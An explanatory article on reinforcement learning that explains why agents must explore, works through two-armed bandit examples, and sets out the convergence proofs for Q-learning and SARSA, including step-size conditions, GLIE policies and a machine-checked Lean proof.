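# Exploration schedules and convergence guarantees in reinforcement learning

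## Why must a learning agent try actions it believes are worse?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. It is never told which action would have been best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as the most important difference from supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. Because the agent sees only the results of its own choices, it must choose at each step between the action with the best record so far (exploitation) and an action whose record may look poor only because it is short (exploration). An exploration schedule is a rule for how often the agent explores as learning goes on. A convergence guarantee is a theorem about where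 the learning ends up under a given schedule.

An agent "believes" an action is worse only in the sense that its stored estimate for that action is lower than its estimate for another. The estimates can be wrong, and a wrong estimate can stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

### States, rewards and values

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The classical theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so a table can hold one number for each state-action pair. They often also assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other, because it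 must return to each state many times.

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. This also keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview (Murphy, 2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

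A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected discounted reward from taking that action there and following some given policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value when all the later actions are optimal. An agent that had the whole table of Q* would have nothing left to learn, since it could act optimally by reading off the highest entry in each state. The Bellman optimality equation pins the table down:

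Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q*(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An action's value is its average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the state it leads to. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells with a goal beyond the third. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Moving from cell 3 into the goal is worth 1, moving from cell 2 to cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and moving from cell 1 to cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving the wrong way, from cell 3 to cell 2, only delays reaching the goal. It is also worth 0.81, because the best move from cell 2 is worth 0.9. Q* is the only table that satisfies the equation for every state and action.

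### Two update rules

A learning agent doesn't know P or R, so it can't solve the equation directly and must estimate Q* from experience, one step at a time. Most of the theory concerns two algorithms: Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, and SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan proposed in 1994. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and takes action a′ there (SARSA is named after this sequence). The two algorithms update the estimate Q(s, a) as follows.

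Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Both move the old estimate part of the way towards a target, the expression in brackets. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far. They differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the actions in the next state, whether or not the agent goes on to take that action, while SARSA uses the estimated value of the action the agent does take. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, and the next state offers two actions with estimates 5 and 3. If the agent explores and takes the second, the Q-learning target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the new estimate is 2.35. The SARSA target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and the new estimate is 2.17.

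In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) split a reinforcement-learning algorithm into a learning policy, which picks actions during learning, and an update rule, which turns the resulting experience into new estimates. In an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning, the update rule need not depend on the learning policy, so the agent could pick actions at random forever and its estimates would still converge to Q*. Kaelbling and colleagues call this property "exploration insensitive", provided the agent tries every action in every state often enough. SARSA is on-policy. It learns the value of its own behaviour, including exploratory moves, so it can reach Q* only if that behaviour becomes optimal in the limit.

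If the agent always takes the greedy action, the one with the highest current estimate, then a′ is the maximising action and the two rules give the same update. Singh and colleagues point out that the resulting algorithm does not, in general, converge to an optimal solution.

### A greedy agent with two arms

The failure needs only one state. A problem with one state and several actions is a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machines that gamblers nicknamed one-armed bandits, and the actions are its arms. Let arm A always pay 0.5. Let arm B pay 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so that B is better by 0.1 on average. The agent pulls B once, then A once, and from then on pulls whichever arm has the higher average so far, with ties going to B. (This is Q-learning with γ = 0 and a step size of 1/n at an arm's nth pull.)

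Arm A's average is 0.5 after a single pull and stays there, so the agent's choice depends only on B's average. A running score for B adds one for each payout and subtracts one for each failure. B's average is below 0.5 exactly when failures outnumber payouts, which first happens when the score reaches −1. The agent then switches to A.

Let x be the probability that the score ever reaches −1. With probability 0.4 the first pull fails and it is there at once. With probability 0.6 the first pull pays, the score stands at +1, and it now has to fall by two. Each fall of one step is the original problem over again and has probability x, so

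x = 0.4 + 0.6 x²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. Since B succeeds more often than it fails, the score drifts upwards and has some chance of never reaching −1. The probability of reaching −1 is therefore less than 1, so it must be 2/3. The same calculation appears in Sigman's lecture notes *Gambler's Ruin Problem* (2009), where it gives the chance that a gambler with one dollar and a 0.6 chance of winning each one-dollar bet eventually goes broke.

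Two greedy agents in three end up on the worse arm and stay there. About three quarters of these failures happen within the first three pulls of B. Waiting does not help, because after the switch the agent pulls only A, which returns 0.5 each time as expected, and B's average stays at its unlucky low value. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the better action as "starved of data". The agent corrects an overestimate because it keeps pulling the arm it overrates, but it never corrects an underestimate that stops it from pulling the arm.

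An agent that always chooses between the arms by coin flip loses an average of 0.05 per pull compared with always choosing B. The greedy agent loses 0.1 per pull in two thirds of runs and, in the long run, nothing in the rest, for an average of about 0.067. In this problem, always acting on the best current estimate is therefore worse than ignoring the estimates.

Starting with more than one pull per arm makes this failure less likely. Ten compulsory pulls of B at the outset reduce the chance of ending on A from 67 to about 41 per cent, and a hundred reduce it to about 3.5 per cent. No fixed number reduces it to zero, and an agent that does not know how close the arms are cannot tell how many pulls would be enough. Until recently, there was little general theory of this failure. The standard textbook example requires every initial sample of the good arm to be zero, and the probability of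 that shrinks exponentially as the number of initial samples grows. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) essentially removes that exponential dependence and presents its results as the first general ones on the failure of the greedy algorithm.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when the greedy agent fails in problems where it knows in advance which combinations of average payoffs are possible. The answer depends on whether there is a decoy, which is a possible but false set of average payoffs that makes an inferior arm the best one while giving that arm's average correctly. In the example, "A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4" is a decoy. An agent that believes it pulls A forever, and no result from A can contradict it. If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, there is a positive probability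 that it stays on the decoy's arm forever. If none exists, the greedy agent's losses grow only logarithmically with time. For instance, there would be no decoy if the agent knew that the two averages must add up to 1.1, because learning that A pays 0.5 would then reveal that B pays 0.6.

Problems in which a greedy agent reliably succeeds are uncommon. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of learning failure as typical for bandits with any given number of arms. The main exceptions are contextual bandits, where each round brings new information, such as the features of a new customer. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy agent can succeed if these contexts vary enough and payoffs depend on them linearly, because the variation provides the exploration the agent needs.

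Greedy learning has also succeeded in larger problems. Singh and colleagues list elevator control, space shuttle scheduling and Tesauro's backgammon program, at the time the best in the world. The dice may partly explain the backgammon result, because they lead to varied positions even when the program always picks the move it rates highest. But none of these systems had a guarantee, and with many states the lock-in can extend further than in a bandit. An unlucky sample in one state lowers the estimates for the actions that lead there, and a greedy agent may then stop visiting a whole region it has barely seen.

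### Schedules, and what a guarantee can promise

The two commonest remedies add randomness to the choice of action.

- Epsilon-greedy choice takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and an action picked uniformly at random with probability ε, the exploration rate.
- Boltzmann choice takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ), where a high temperature τ makes the choice nearly uniform and a low one makes it nearly greedy.

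Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration behave differently when the value estimates are close. Murphy reproduces a comparison with two actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. Epsilon-greedy picks the lower-valued action 5 per cent of the time, whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration picks it 45 per cent of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

An exploration schedule sets how ε or τ changes during learning. It may hold the value constant, lower it with the total number of steps, or lower it separately in each state according to how often the agent has been there. Singh and colleagues' main distinction is between persistent exploration, which never stops, and decaying exploration, under which the agent becomes increasingly greedy. An agent that explores persistently can keep adapting if the environment changes, but its actions never settle on the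 optimal ones. They may settle if exploration decays, but the agent then adapts more and more slowly.

The right exploration schedule depends on which guarantee one wants. Some theorems show that the agent's estimates become correct, meaning that Q converges to Q*. Others show that its choices approach optimal ones. A third kind bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the first step. The first two guarantees usually hold "with probability one", which means that exceptions are conceivable, like a fair coin that never lands heads, but together have probability zero. By contrast, the greedy agent above finds the better arm with probability only one third.

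The two-armed problem shows how far these promises can come apart.

| Learning policy | Do the estimates become correct? | Does the behaviour become optimal? | Long-run average loss per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | In one run in three | In one run in three | about 0.067 |
| Uniformly random | Yes | No | 0.05 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | Yes | No, 5 per cent of pulls go to A | 0.005 |
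| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling to zero slowly enough | Yes | Yes | tends to 0 |

Even an agent that satisfies every entry in the last row can perform badly for a long time. Its average loss can tend to zero while its total loss becomes very large, and it could explore at random for its first million pulls. Kaelbling and colleagues call eventual convergence to optimal behaviour "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", since an agent that quickly reaches 99 per cent of the optimum may be preferable to one that is certain to reach the optimum eventually but learns slowly at first. They consider regret a more appropriate measure because it counts mistakes whenever they happen, though they say results about it are hard to obtain.

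## What does the proof that Q-learning converges require?

The classical guarantee for Q-learning covers only the value estimates. Under a few conditions, the table of estimates converges to Q* with probability one, and only one of these conditions restricts how the agent behaves. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, published the first complete proof, which assumes bounded rewards. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, then derived the result from stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy measurements. Their proofs assume only that the rewards have bounded variance.

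In its standard form the theorem has five premises:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and a table holds a separate estimate for each state-action pair.
2. The discount factor γ is below 1.
3. The variance of the rewards is bounded.
4. The agent updates every state-action pair infinitely often.
5. For each pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1. Added up over that pair's own updates, they have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum.

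Premise 4 is redundant because premise 5 implies it. As Regehr and Ayoub (2021) point out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, step sizes of at most 1 cannot add up to infinity over finitely many updates. Premise 4 is still worth listing separately because it is the condition on behaviour, and Watkins and Dayan call it the most important one.

### From estimates to errors

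The proof follows the error in each entry of the table, Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a), and shows that every error goes to zero. Subtracting Q*(s, a) from both sides of the Q-learning update gives

new Δ(s, a) = (1 − α) Δ(s, a) + α F, where F = r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q*(s, a)

F is the error of the target. An update therefore mixes the old error with the target's error, and the proof has to show that the target's error is smaller on average.

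The Bellman optimality equation makes this possible. Replacing Q*(s, a) by the right-hand side of that equation cancels the average reward, and the expected value of F becomes

E[F] = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ max_b Q(s′, b) − max_b Q*(s′, b) ]

The maxima of two lists never differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries. If the estimates in s′ are 5 and 3 and the true values are 4 and 4.5, the maxima differ by 0.5 while the entries differ by as much as 1.5. Averaging over the possible next states can't give a difference larger than the largest one being averaged. The expected error of the target is therefore at most γ times the largest error in the table. With γ = 0.9 and no entry wrong by more than 10, the expected error is at most 9.

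The expected Q-learning target is a contraction with factor γ in the max norm, which is the largest absolute entry of a table. This means that if we compute the expected targets from two different Q-tables, the largest absolute difference between the resulting tables is at most γ times the largest absolute difference between the original ones.

By this point, the argument no longer depends on the learning policy. The next state has distribution P(s′ | s, a), regardless of why the agent chose action a in state s, and the maximum in the target does not depend on the agent's next action.

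The max norm is also why Q-learning needed a new theorem. Tsitsiklis notes that the standard method in stochastic approximation is to show that a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean length, falls on average. In Q-learning, such a measure may rise. Suppose that 100 states, with one action each, all lead to the same other state. The estimate for that state is wrong by 1, and every other estimate is right. With γ = 0.9, one full round of exact updates corrects the wrong estimate but makes the other 100 wrong by 0.9 each. The largest error falls from 1 to 0.9, but the Euclidean length of the error (the square root of the sum of squares) rises from 1 to 9.

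### Averaging out the noise

The contraction holds only on average. A single target depends on one random reward and one random next state, so F equals its expected value plus noise. The noise may depend on the past, but its mean given the past is zero.

Tsitsiklis handles the two parts of the error separately. Let W be the part of an entry's error that comes from noise alone. W starts at zero, and each update replaces it with (1 − α) W plus α times the new noise. If the noise has bounded variance, the step-size conditions make W converge to zero.

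Suppose that after some time no error in the table exceeds D. Without noise, each update would mix an entry's old error with a target error of at most γD. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the weight on the old error shrinks towards zero, and the bound on the entry's error falls towards γD. The noise adds W, which also shrinks towards zero. With γ = 0.9, all errors in the table therefore eventually stay within 0.95D. Repeating the argument from this new bound drives the errors towards zero, and after 100 rounds the bound is about 0.6 per cent of D. Each round may take far longer than the one before, so this argument by itself doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

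The rounds must start from a finite D, which is easy to find when rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and no starting estimate exceeds 1/(1 − γ), then no target ever exceeds 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ). When single rewards can be arbitrarily large, Tsitsiklis needs a separate, longer argument to show that the estimates stay bounded.

Singh and colleagues package all of this as a lemma that no longer mentions Q-learning. It concerns any random process of the form

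Δ_{t+1}(x) = (1 − α_t(x)) Δ_t(x) + α_t(x) F_t(x)

where x ranges over a set X. Write ‖Δ‖ for the max norm, possibly with fixed weights on the entries. If the following four conditions hold, Δ_t converges to zero with probability one.

- X is finite.
- 0 ≤ α_t(x) ≤ 1, Σ_t α_t(x) = ∞ and Σ_t α_t(x)² < ∞, with probability one.
- ‖E[F_t | past]‖ ≤ κ ‖Δ_t‖ + c_t, where κ is at least 0 and below 1, and c_t converges to zero with probability one.
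- Var[F_t(x) | past] ≤ K (1 + ‖Δ_t‖)² for some constant K.

For Q-learning, x is a state-action pair, and α_t(x) is zero for every pair except the one the agent has just tried. The third condition holds with κ = γ and c_t = 0 because of the contraction (c_t is there for SARSA). The fourth allows the noise to grow no faster than in proportion to the errors. Q-learning meets it because the estimates enter the target only through a single maximum multiplied by γ.

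### The original proof as a card game

Watkins and Dayan built an artificial decision problem, the action-replay process, from the agent's history, instead of using stochastic approximation in this way. They explained the process as a card game.

Each card records one step of experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the step size. The newest card is on top, and a card at the bottom holds the starting estimates. A player who wants to take action a in state s goes down from the top, discarding cards until one matches s and a. The player then tosses a coin whose chance of heads is the step size on that card. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps looking. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state, and continues with the cards underneath. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting estimate, and the game ends.

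After n steps of learning, the Q-learning estimates are exactly the optimal values of this game played with n cards. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transition probabilities converge to those of the real task, so its optimal values converge to Q*. Regehr and Ayoub rewrote the proof for students. Their version relies on only one outside result, Robbins and Monro's 1951 theorem on averaging out noise. The two step-size conditions are named after Robbins and Monro.

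### Three ways to choose the step size

The coin tosses are useful for comparing step sizes. In this example, the agent always pulls the two-armed problem's arm B, which pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. There is one state and γ is 0, so the estimate is a weighted average of past payouts.

| Step size at the nth pull | Sum | Sum of squares | Estimate of arm B in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
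| 1/n | infinite | 1.64 | converges to 0.6 |
| 1/n² | 1.64 | 1.08 | converges to a random number |
| 0.1 | infinite | infinite | keeps fluctuating around 0.6 |

With a learning rate of 1/n, the player is equally likely to stop at any card in the deck. The probability of stopping at the newest card is 1/n. The probability of stopping at the one below it is (1 − 1/n) × 1/(n − 1), which is also 1/n, and the same holds for every card further down. The estimate is therefore the average of all payouts. Its standard deviation is about 0.05 after 100 pulls and 0.005 after 10,000.

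With 1/n², the step sizes shrink so fast that the agent stops learning. In the long run, the kth payout has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) in the estimate, so the first payout has 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The first ten together hold 91 per cent of the weight. In 40 per cent of runs, the first pull of arm B pays nothing, and the estimate can never rise above 0.5 because all later payouts together have a weight of only 1/2. Arm A always pays 0.5, so in these runs the agent ranks B below A despite unlimited data on B, even though B is the better arm.

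With a constant step size of 0.1, the latest payout always has a weight of 0.1, however many came before it, so the agent keeps learning but its estimate never converges. The estimate eventually fluctuates around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, and it is below 0.5 roughly one time in five. A smaller constant reduces the fluctuation but doesn't remove it. For Q-learning in general, Nanda and Chen (2025) prove in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* that with a small enough constant step size, the effect of the starting estimates decays geometrically. Their bound on the remaining mean-square error scales with the step size.

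The infinite sum of step sizes lets the agent move any distance from a bad initial estimate, and the finite sum of their squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero. The second condition matters only with noise. When rewards and transitions are deterministic, a constant step size converges too. Even with noise, the second condition is stricter than necessary. Step sizes of 1/√n have an infinite sum of squares, but arm B's estimate still converges to 0.6 because the payouts are bounded and the estimate averages over an increasingly long stretch of recent pulls.

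### Removing the other premises

If the agent tries an action in a state only finitely many times, an unlucky sample can leave that Q-table entry wrong forever, as happens when the greedy agent abandons arm B. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that requiring infinite visits may seem strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition when rewards and transitions are random.

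The task must also make those visits possible. Nanda and Chen assume that under some policy the agent can get from every state to every other. They call the resulting chain of states irreducible, and for a finite MDP the assumption is equivalent to the MDP being communicating. The agent doesn't have to find or follow that policy.

Their Proposition 3.7 shows that the assumption is necessary. They consider a problem with one action per state, a reward of 1 everywhere, and γ = 0, so Q* is 1 in every state. If the chain is not irreducible, then for any step sizes there is a starting table from which the largest error stays above some fixed positive number forever. For example, suppose state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads only back to itself. An agent that starts in state 2 never visits state 1, so a starting estimate of 0 for state 1 remains 0, and the error there is always 1.

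That error does not harm the agent's performance, because the agent will never need the value of state 1. The proposition also assumes a single unbroken run. Watkins and Dayan do not require this, since they allow a step of experience to begin in a different state from the one where the last step ended. A simulator that sometimes restarts the agent in state 1 would therefore fix the problem in the example. Irreducibility is also not sufficient, because the greedy agent fails in the two-armed problem, which is trivially communicating because it has only one state.

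The discount factor supplies the contraction, which is no longer guaranteed at γ = 1. For example, suppose a single state has one action, which leads back to that state. If the reward is 1, each target is the current estimate plus 1, so the estimate grows without limit. If the reward is 0, each target equals the current estimate, so the estimate never moves from its starting value, and every number solves the Bellman equation. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) add in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* that when the agent updates entries one at a time, some of the values it uses are out of date, and at γ = 1 the process may converge to the wrong answer.

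Tasks that end are an important exception. Jaakkola and colleagues show that if every policy eventually reaches a terminal state with no further rewards or costs, the update is still a contraction in a suitably weighted max norm. Tsitsiklis extends the result to some undiscounted tasks in which bad policies never reach a terminal state.

The condition on the variance excludes rewards that are usually moderate but occasionally enormous. Suppose rewards average 0 and the probability that a reward exceeds x in size falls as x^(−1.5). The mean exists, but the variance is infinite. Let the step size at the nth update be n^(−0.6), which satisfies both sum conditions. The nth reward exceeds n^0.6 in size with probability of about n^(−0.9). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so if the rewards are independent, such large rewards occur infinitely often. Each one shifts the estimate by about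 1 or more, so the estimate never settles. With steps of 1/n, the estimate is the plain average, which would still converge here by the law of large numbers. Finite variance is therefore not always necessary, but assuming it lets the theorem cover every step-size sequence that meets the two conditions.

The proof relies on a table because it bounds the entries one by one, and updating the entry for one state-action pair leaves all the others unchanged. When estimates share parameters, correcting one can make another less accurate. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations, as Watkins had shown in 1989.

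### Random behaviour is enough

The five premises don't require the agent to act well or to improve. In a communicating MDP, an agent that always chooses its actions uniformly at random satisfies the condition on visits, though its behaviour never improves.

Tsitsiklis's version of the proof also allows the agent's choices to depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as they don't depend on the noise in the coming update. It allows updates that use outdated estimates, as happens when several processors share the work. The agent need not visit the state-action pairs in any stable proportion. Tsitsiklis avoided another proof technique, which replaces the random process with a differential equation, partly because it would have required well-defined long-run visiting frequencies.

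An agent that has learned at random can still use its table by switching to greedy actions. Nanda and Chen show that if no estimate is wrong by more than e, the greedy policy falls short of optimal by at most 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and errors of at most 0.01, that is 0.18 in total discounted reward. But the convergence theorem does not specify when the errors become that small, so the agent cannot use it to determine when switching is safe.

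### A machine-checked version

Convergence proofs of this kind are easy to get wrong. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites a peer-reviewed paper on a related algorithm; that paper's erratum indicates that a major result was entirely wrong. In November 2025 Zhang published the first formal verification that Q-learning converges, written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The verified theorem differs from the classical one in two ways that matter for exploration.

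The formal theorem assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy throughout. Under that policy, every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the chain of pairs must be aperiodic, meaning that the possible numbers of steps between visits to the same pair have no common divisor greater than one. The step size at step t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, where 2/3 < ν < 1. Under these conditions, the estimates converge to Q* with probability one.

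Here t counts all the agent's steps, not the visits to a particular pair. With ν = 0.8, the step size at step 998 is about 0.004, whether the agent is updating a pair for the first time or the five-hundredth. Zhang chose this form because practitioners rarely keep a separate counter for each pair, and thinks the counter mainly serves to simplify proofs. Without it, the proof must also show that the step sizes used on each pair's own visits have an infinite sum, which can fail if the visits become too rare. A fixed policy on an irreducible chain prevents this by giving every pair a steady share of the steps. *Convergence of Batch Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation With Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses irreducibility in the same way for TD(λ), a method that estimates the value of a fixed policy.

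The proof technique determines the range of ν, which excludes ν = 1. Proofs on paper already cover that case, and Zhang expects it to be straightforward to add. A companion theorem, also in Lean, covers independent samples instead of a continuous run and allows any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions.

Zhang replaces the awkward max norm with the p-norm, which is smooth. It raises the errors to the power p, adds them up and takes the pth root. For large p, it is close to the max norm and preserves enough of the contraction for the standard method to work. The required p can be very large. With γ = 0.9 and ten state-action pairs visited equally often, each pair gets one update in ten, so an average update shrinks the largest error only to 0.99 of its size, and p has to exceed about 229.

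Proving one fact about conditional averages in a Markov chain, which a human reader would accept at a glance, took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project. The restriction to a fixed policy will be harder to remove. An epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann agent changes its policy whenever its estimates change, and Zhang expects that handling this case will require major changes to the framework. The formal theorem therefore covers an agent that always acts at random, but not one that uses what it learns to choose its actions. For that agent, the guarantee comes from Tsitsiklis's pen-and-paper proof.

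## Why does SARSA also need exploration to fade?

Because SARSA is on-policy, exploration that never stops leaves a lasting error in its estimates of Q*.

The two-armed problem shows how much continued exploration changes SARSA's estimates when future rewards count. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, arm B averages 0.6, and γ is now 0.9. Always pulling B has a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, so Q* is 6 for B and 0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.9 for A. An agent that chooses by coin flip averages 0.55 per pull, so its expected discounted return is 0.55/(1 − 0.9) = 5.5. Its SARSA estimates converge to 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.55 for B and 5.45 for A. More data can't remove this error, because these are the correct values for an agent that keeps flipping coins.

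### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

Singh and colleagues identified a class of learning policies under which the error disappears. They call it GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", and define it by two conditions:

- Infinite exploration: the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
- Greediness in the limit: the probability that the agent takes a non-greedy action goes to zero.

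In a communicating MDP, infinite exploration implies Q-learning's condition on visits, even though it only covers states that the agent visits infinitely often. Suppose the agent visited some states infinitely often and the rest only finitely often. Because the MDP is communicating, at least one action in the first group of states would lead to the second group with positive probability. The agent takes that action infinitely often, so it would keep reaching the second group, which is a contradiction.

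Simple learning policies tend to meet only one of the two conditions. The last column gives SARSA's long-run estimate for arm B, whose optimal value is 6.

| Learning policy | Infinite exploration? | Greedy in the limit? | SARSA's estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | No | Yes | depends on early luck |
| Uniformly random | Yes | No | 5.55 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε fixed at 0.1 | Yes | No | 5.955 |
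| Random for a fixed period, then greedy | No | Yes | depends on the random period |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε falling to zero slowly enough | Yes | Yes | 6 |

Exploring for a fixed period and then committing is the easiest of these to mistake for GLIE. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024), which applies SARSA to bandits whose payoffs recover between pulls, classes such a policy as GLIE because it ends up greedy. But it also says that the policy does not guarantee infinite updates, so the policy isn't GLIE by the original definition. The missing updates matter even when the random period is long. If SARSA has learned the coin-flip values by the time the agent commits to B, its estimate for A stays at 5.45, although A is worth 5.9 to an agent that will pull B from then on. The agent still ranks the arms correctly here, but in a larger task an action may look bad only because the agent was still behaving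 randomly when it last tried it.

The two conditions are compatible because an agent can explore infinitely often even as its exploration rate falls toward zero. For example, it can explore with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1.

### Q-learning plus a shrinking correction

The convergence theorem for SARSA keeps the premises of the Q-learning theorem and also requires the learning policy to be GLIE. It reaches a stronger conclusion, that with probability one the estimates converge to Q* and the learning policy converges to an optimal policy.

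Most of the proof is already in place. Write F for the error of the target, as before. For SARSA it splits into two parts:

F = [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q*(s, a) ] + C, where C = γ [ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The first bracket is exactly the target error of Q-learning, whose expected size is at most γ times the largest error in the table. The correction C is zero when the next action a′ is greedy and negative or zero otherwise. Its average size is therefore at most

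γ × (probability of a non-greedy action) × (spread of the Q-values)

where the spread is the largest difference between the highest and lowest estimates in any one state. Take a next state with two actions, estimated at 5 and 3, and γ = 0.9. If the agent chooses by coin flip, the correction averages −0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.9. Under epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 it averages −0.09, and with ε = 0.01 it averages −0.009.

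The general lemma of the previous section allows the expected target error to exceed its contracting part by a term c_t, provided that c_t converges to zero. For SARSA, c_t is the correction. Greediness in the limit sends the probability of a non-greedy action to zero, and the lemma does not require any particular speed. The spread must also stay bounded, because if it doubled every time the exploration rate halved, the product of the two would never shrink.

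To rule this out, Singh and colleagues compare SARSA with two imaginary Q-learning processes. Both start from SARSA's initial table and then update the same state-action pairs in the same order, with the same step sizes, rewards and next states. One uses the usual maximum over next actions, and the other uses the minimum. Call their tables U and L. If every SARSA estimate lies between the matching entries of L and U before an update, then

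min_b L(s′, b) ≤ L(s′, a′) ≤ Q(s′, a′) ≤ U(s′, a′) ≤ max_b U(s′, b)

So SARSA's target lies between the targets of L and U, and since all three processes mix the old estimate and the target in the same proportions, SARSA's new estimate lies between theirs too. U converges to Q*. L also converges, because taking a minimum gives a contraction just as taking a maximum does, and its limit is the value of each action if all later actions are the worst available. Since L and U both converge, SARSA's estimates stay bounded.

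The SARSA agent chooses all the actions, so this comparison relies on Q-learning being off-policy. The comparison works for any learning policy with infinite exploration, whether or not the policy is GLIE. In the two-armed problem, L settles at 0.6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1 for arm B and U settles at 6, with the coin-flip estimate of 5.55 between them.

Once the value estimates converge, the agent's behaviour does too. Suppose the best action's value exceeds the next best's by at least g in every state. When every estimate's error is below g/2, the greedy action is optimal, and the probability that the agent takes any other action goes to zero as exploration fades.

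The same argument covers related algorithms. Expected SARSA replaces the value of the sampled next action in the target with an average over all the actions the policy might take. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) studies a more cautious version, which gives weight κ to the value of the worst next action and weight 1 − κ to the average. Averaging and the weight on the worst action both make the target differ from the maximum over next actions. The proof combines these two differences into one correction term, which vanishes only if the policy is GLIE and κ also goes to zero.

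A GLIE policy is useful for Q-learning too, even though Q-learning can find Q* without one. Singh and colleagues note that if an algorithm's estimates stay bounded and converge to Q*, its behaviour will also converge when the learning policy is GLIE. With fading exploration, then, Q-learning and SARSA both converge to Q* and optimal behaviour, so the choice between them matters most while the agent is still exploring or if it never stops.

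### If exploration never fades

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), SARSA with a fixed exploration rate converges to the Q-values of the epsilon-greedy policy rather than to Q*. This seems circular because the epsilon-greedy policy depends on the estimates that SARSA is still changing, so it isn't obvious that there is any fixed policy for them to settle on.

Singh and colleagues prove that there is one for every rank-based learning policy. Such a policy sorts the actions in a state by their current estimates and takes the ith best with a fixed probability T(i), where better ranks never get lower probabilities. Epsilon-greedy choice with m actions is the case T(1) = 1 − ε + ε/m, with ε/m for every other rank. SARSA's estimates then converge to the table Q̄ that solves

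Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_i T(i) × (ith largest of the values Q̄(s′, ·))

This is the Bellman optimality equation with the maximum replaced by a weighted average of the sorted values. The replacement preserves the contraction because if corresponding entries of two lists differ by at most some amount, their ith largest values also differ by at most that amount. Averaging with fixed weights can't increase the difference. In the earlier example of 5 and 3 against 4 and 4.5, the second largest values differ by 1, which is less than the largest difference between corresponding entries, 1.5. So the equation has exactly one solution, and the general lemma applies with no correction term.

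Q̄ is also optimal in a restricted sense, because ranking the actions by Q̄ gives the highest reward possible for an agent that must use the probabilities T. To prove this, Singh and colleagues construct another MDP in which each "action" is a complete ranking of the original actions (with four actions, there are 24 rankings). Each ranking's reward and transition probabilities are averages over the original actions, weighted by the probabilities T assigns to their ranks. The best ranking in this MDP gives the largest probability to the action with the highest value, the next largest to the second highest, and so on, as the SARSA agent does with Q̄.

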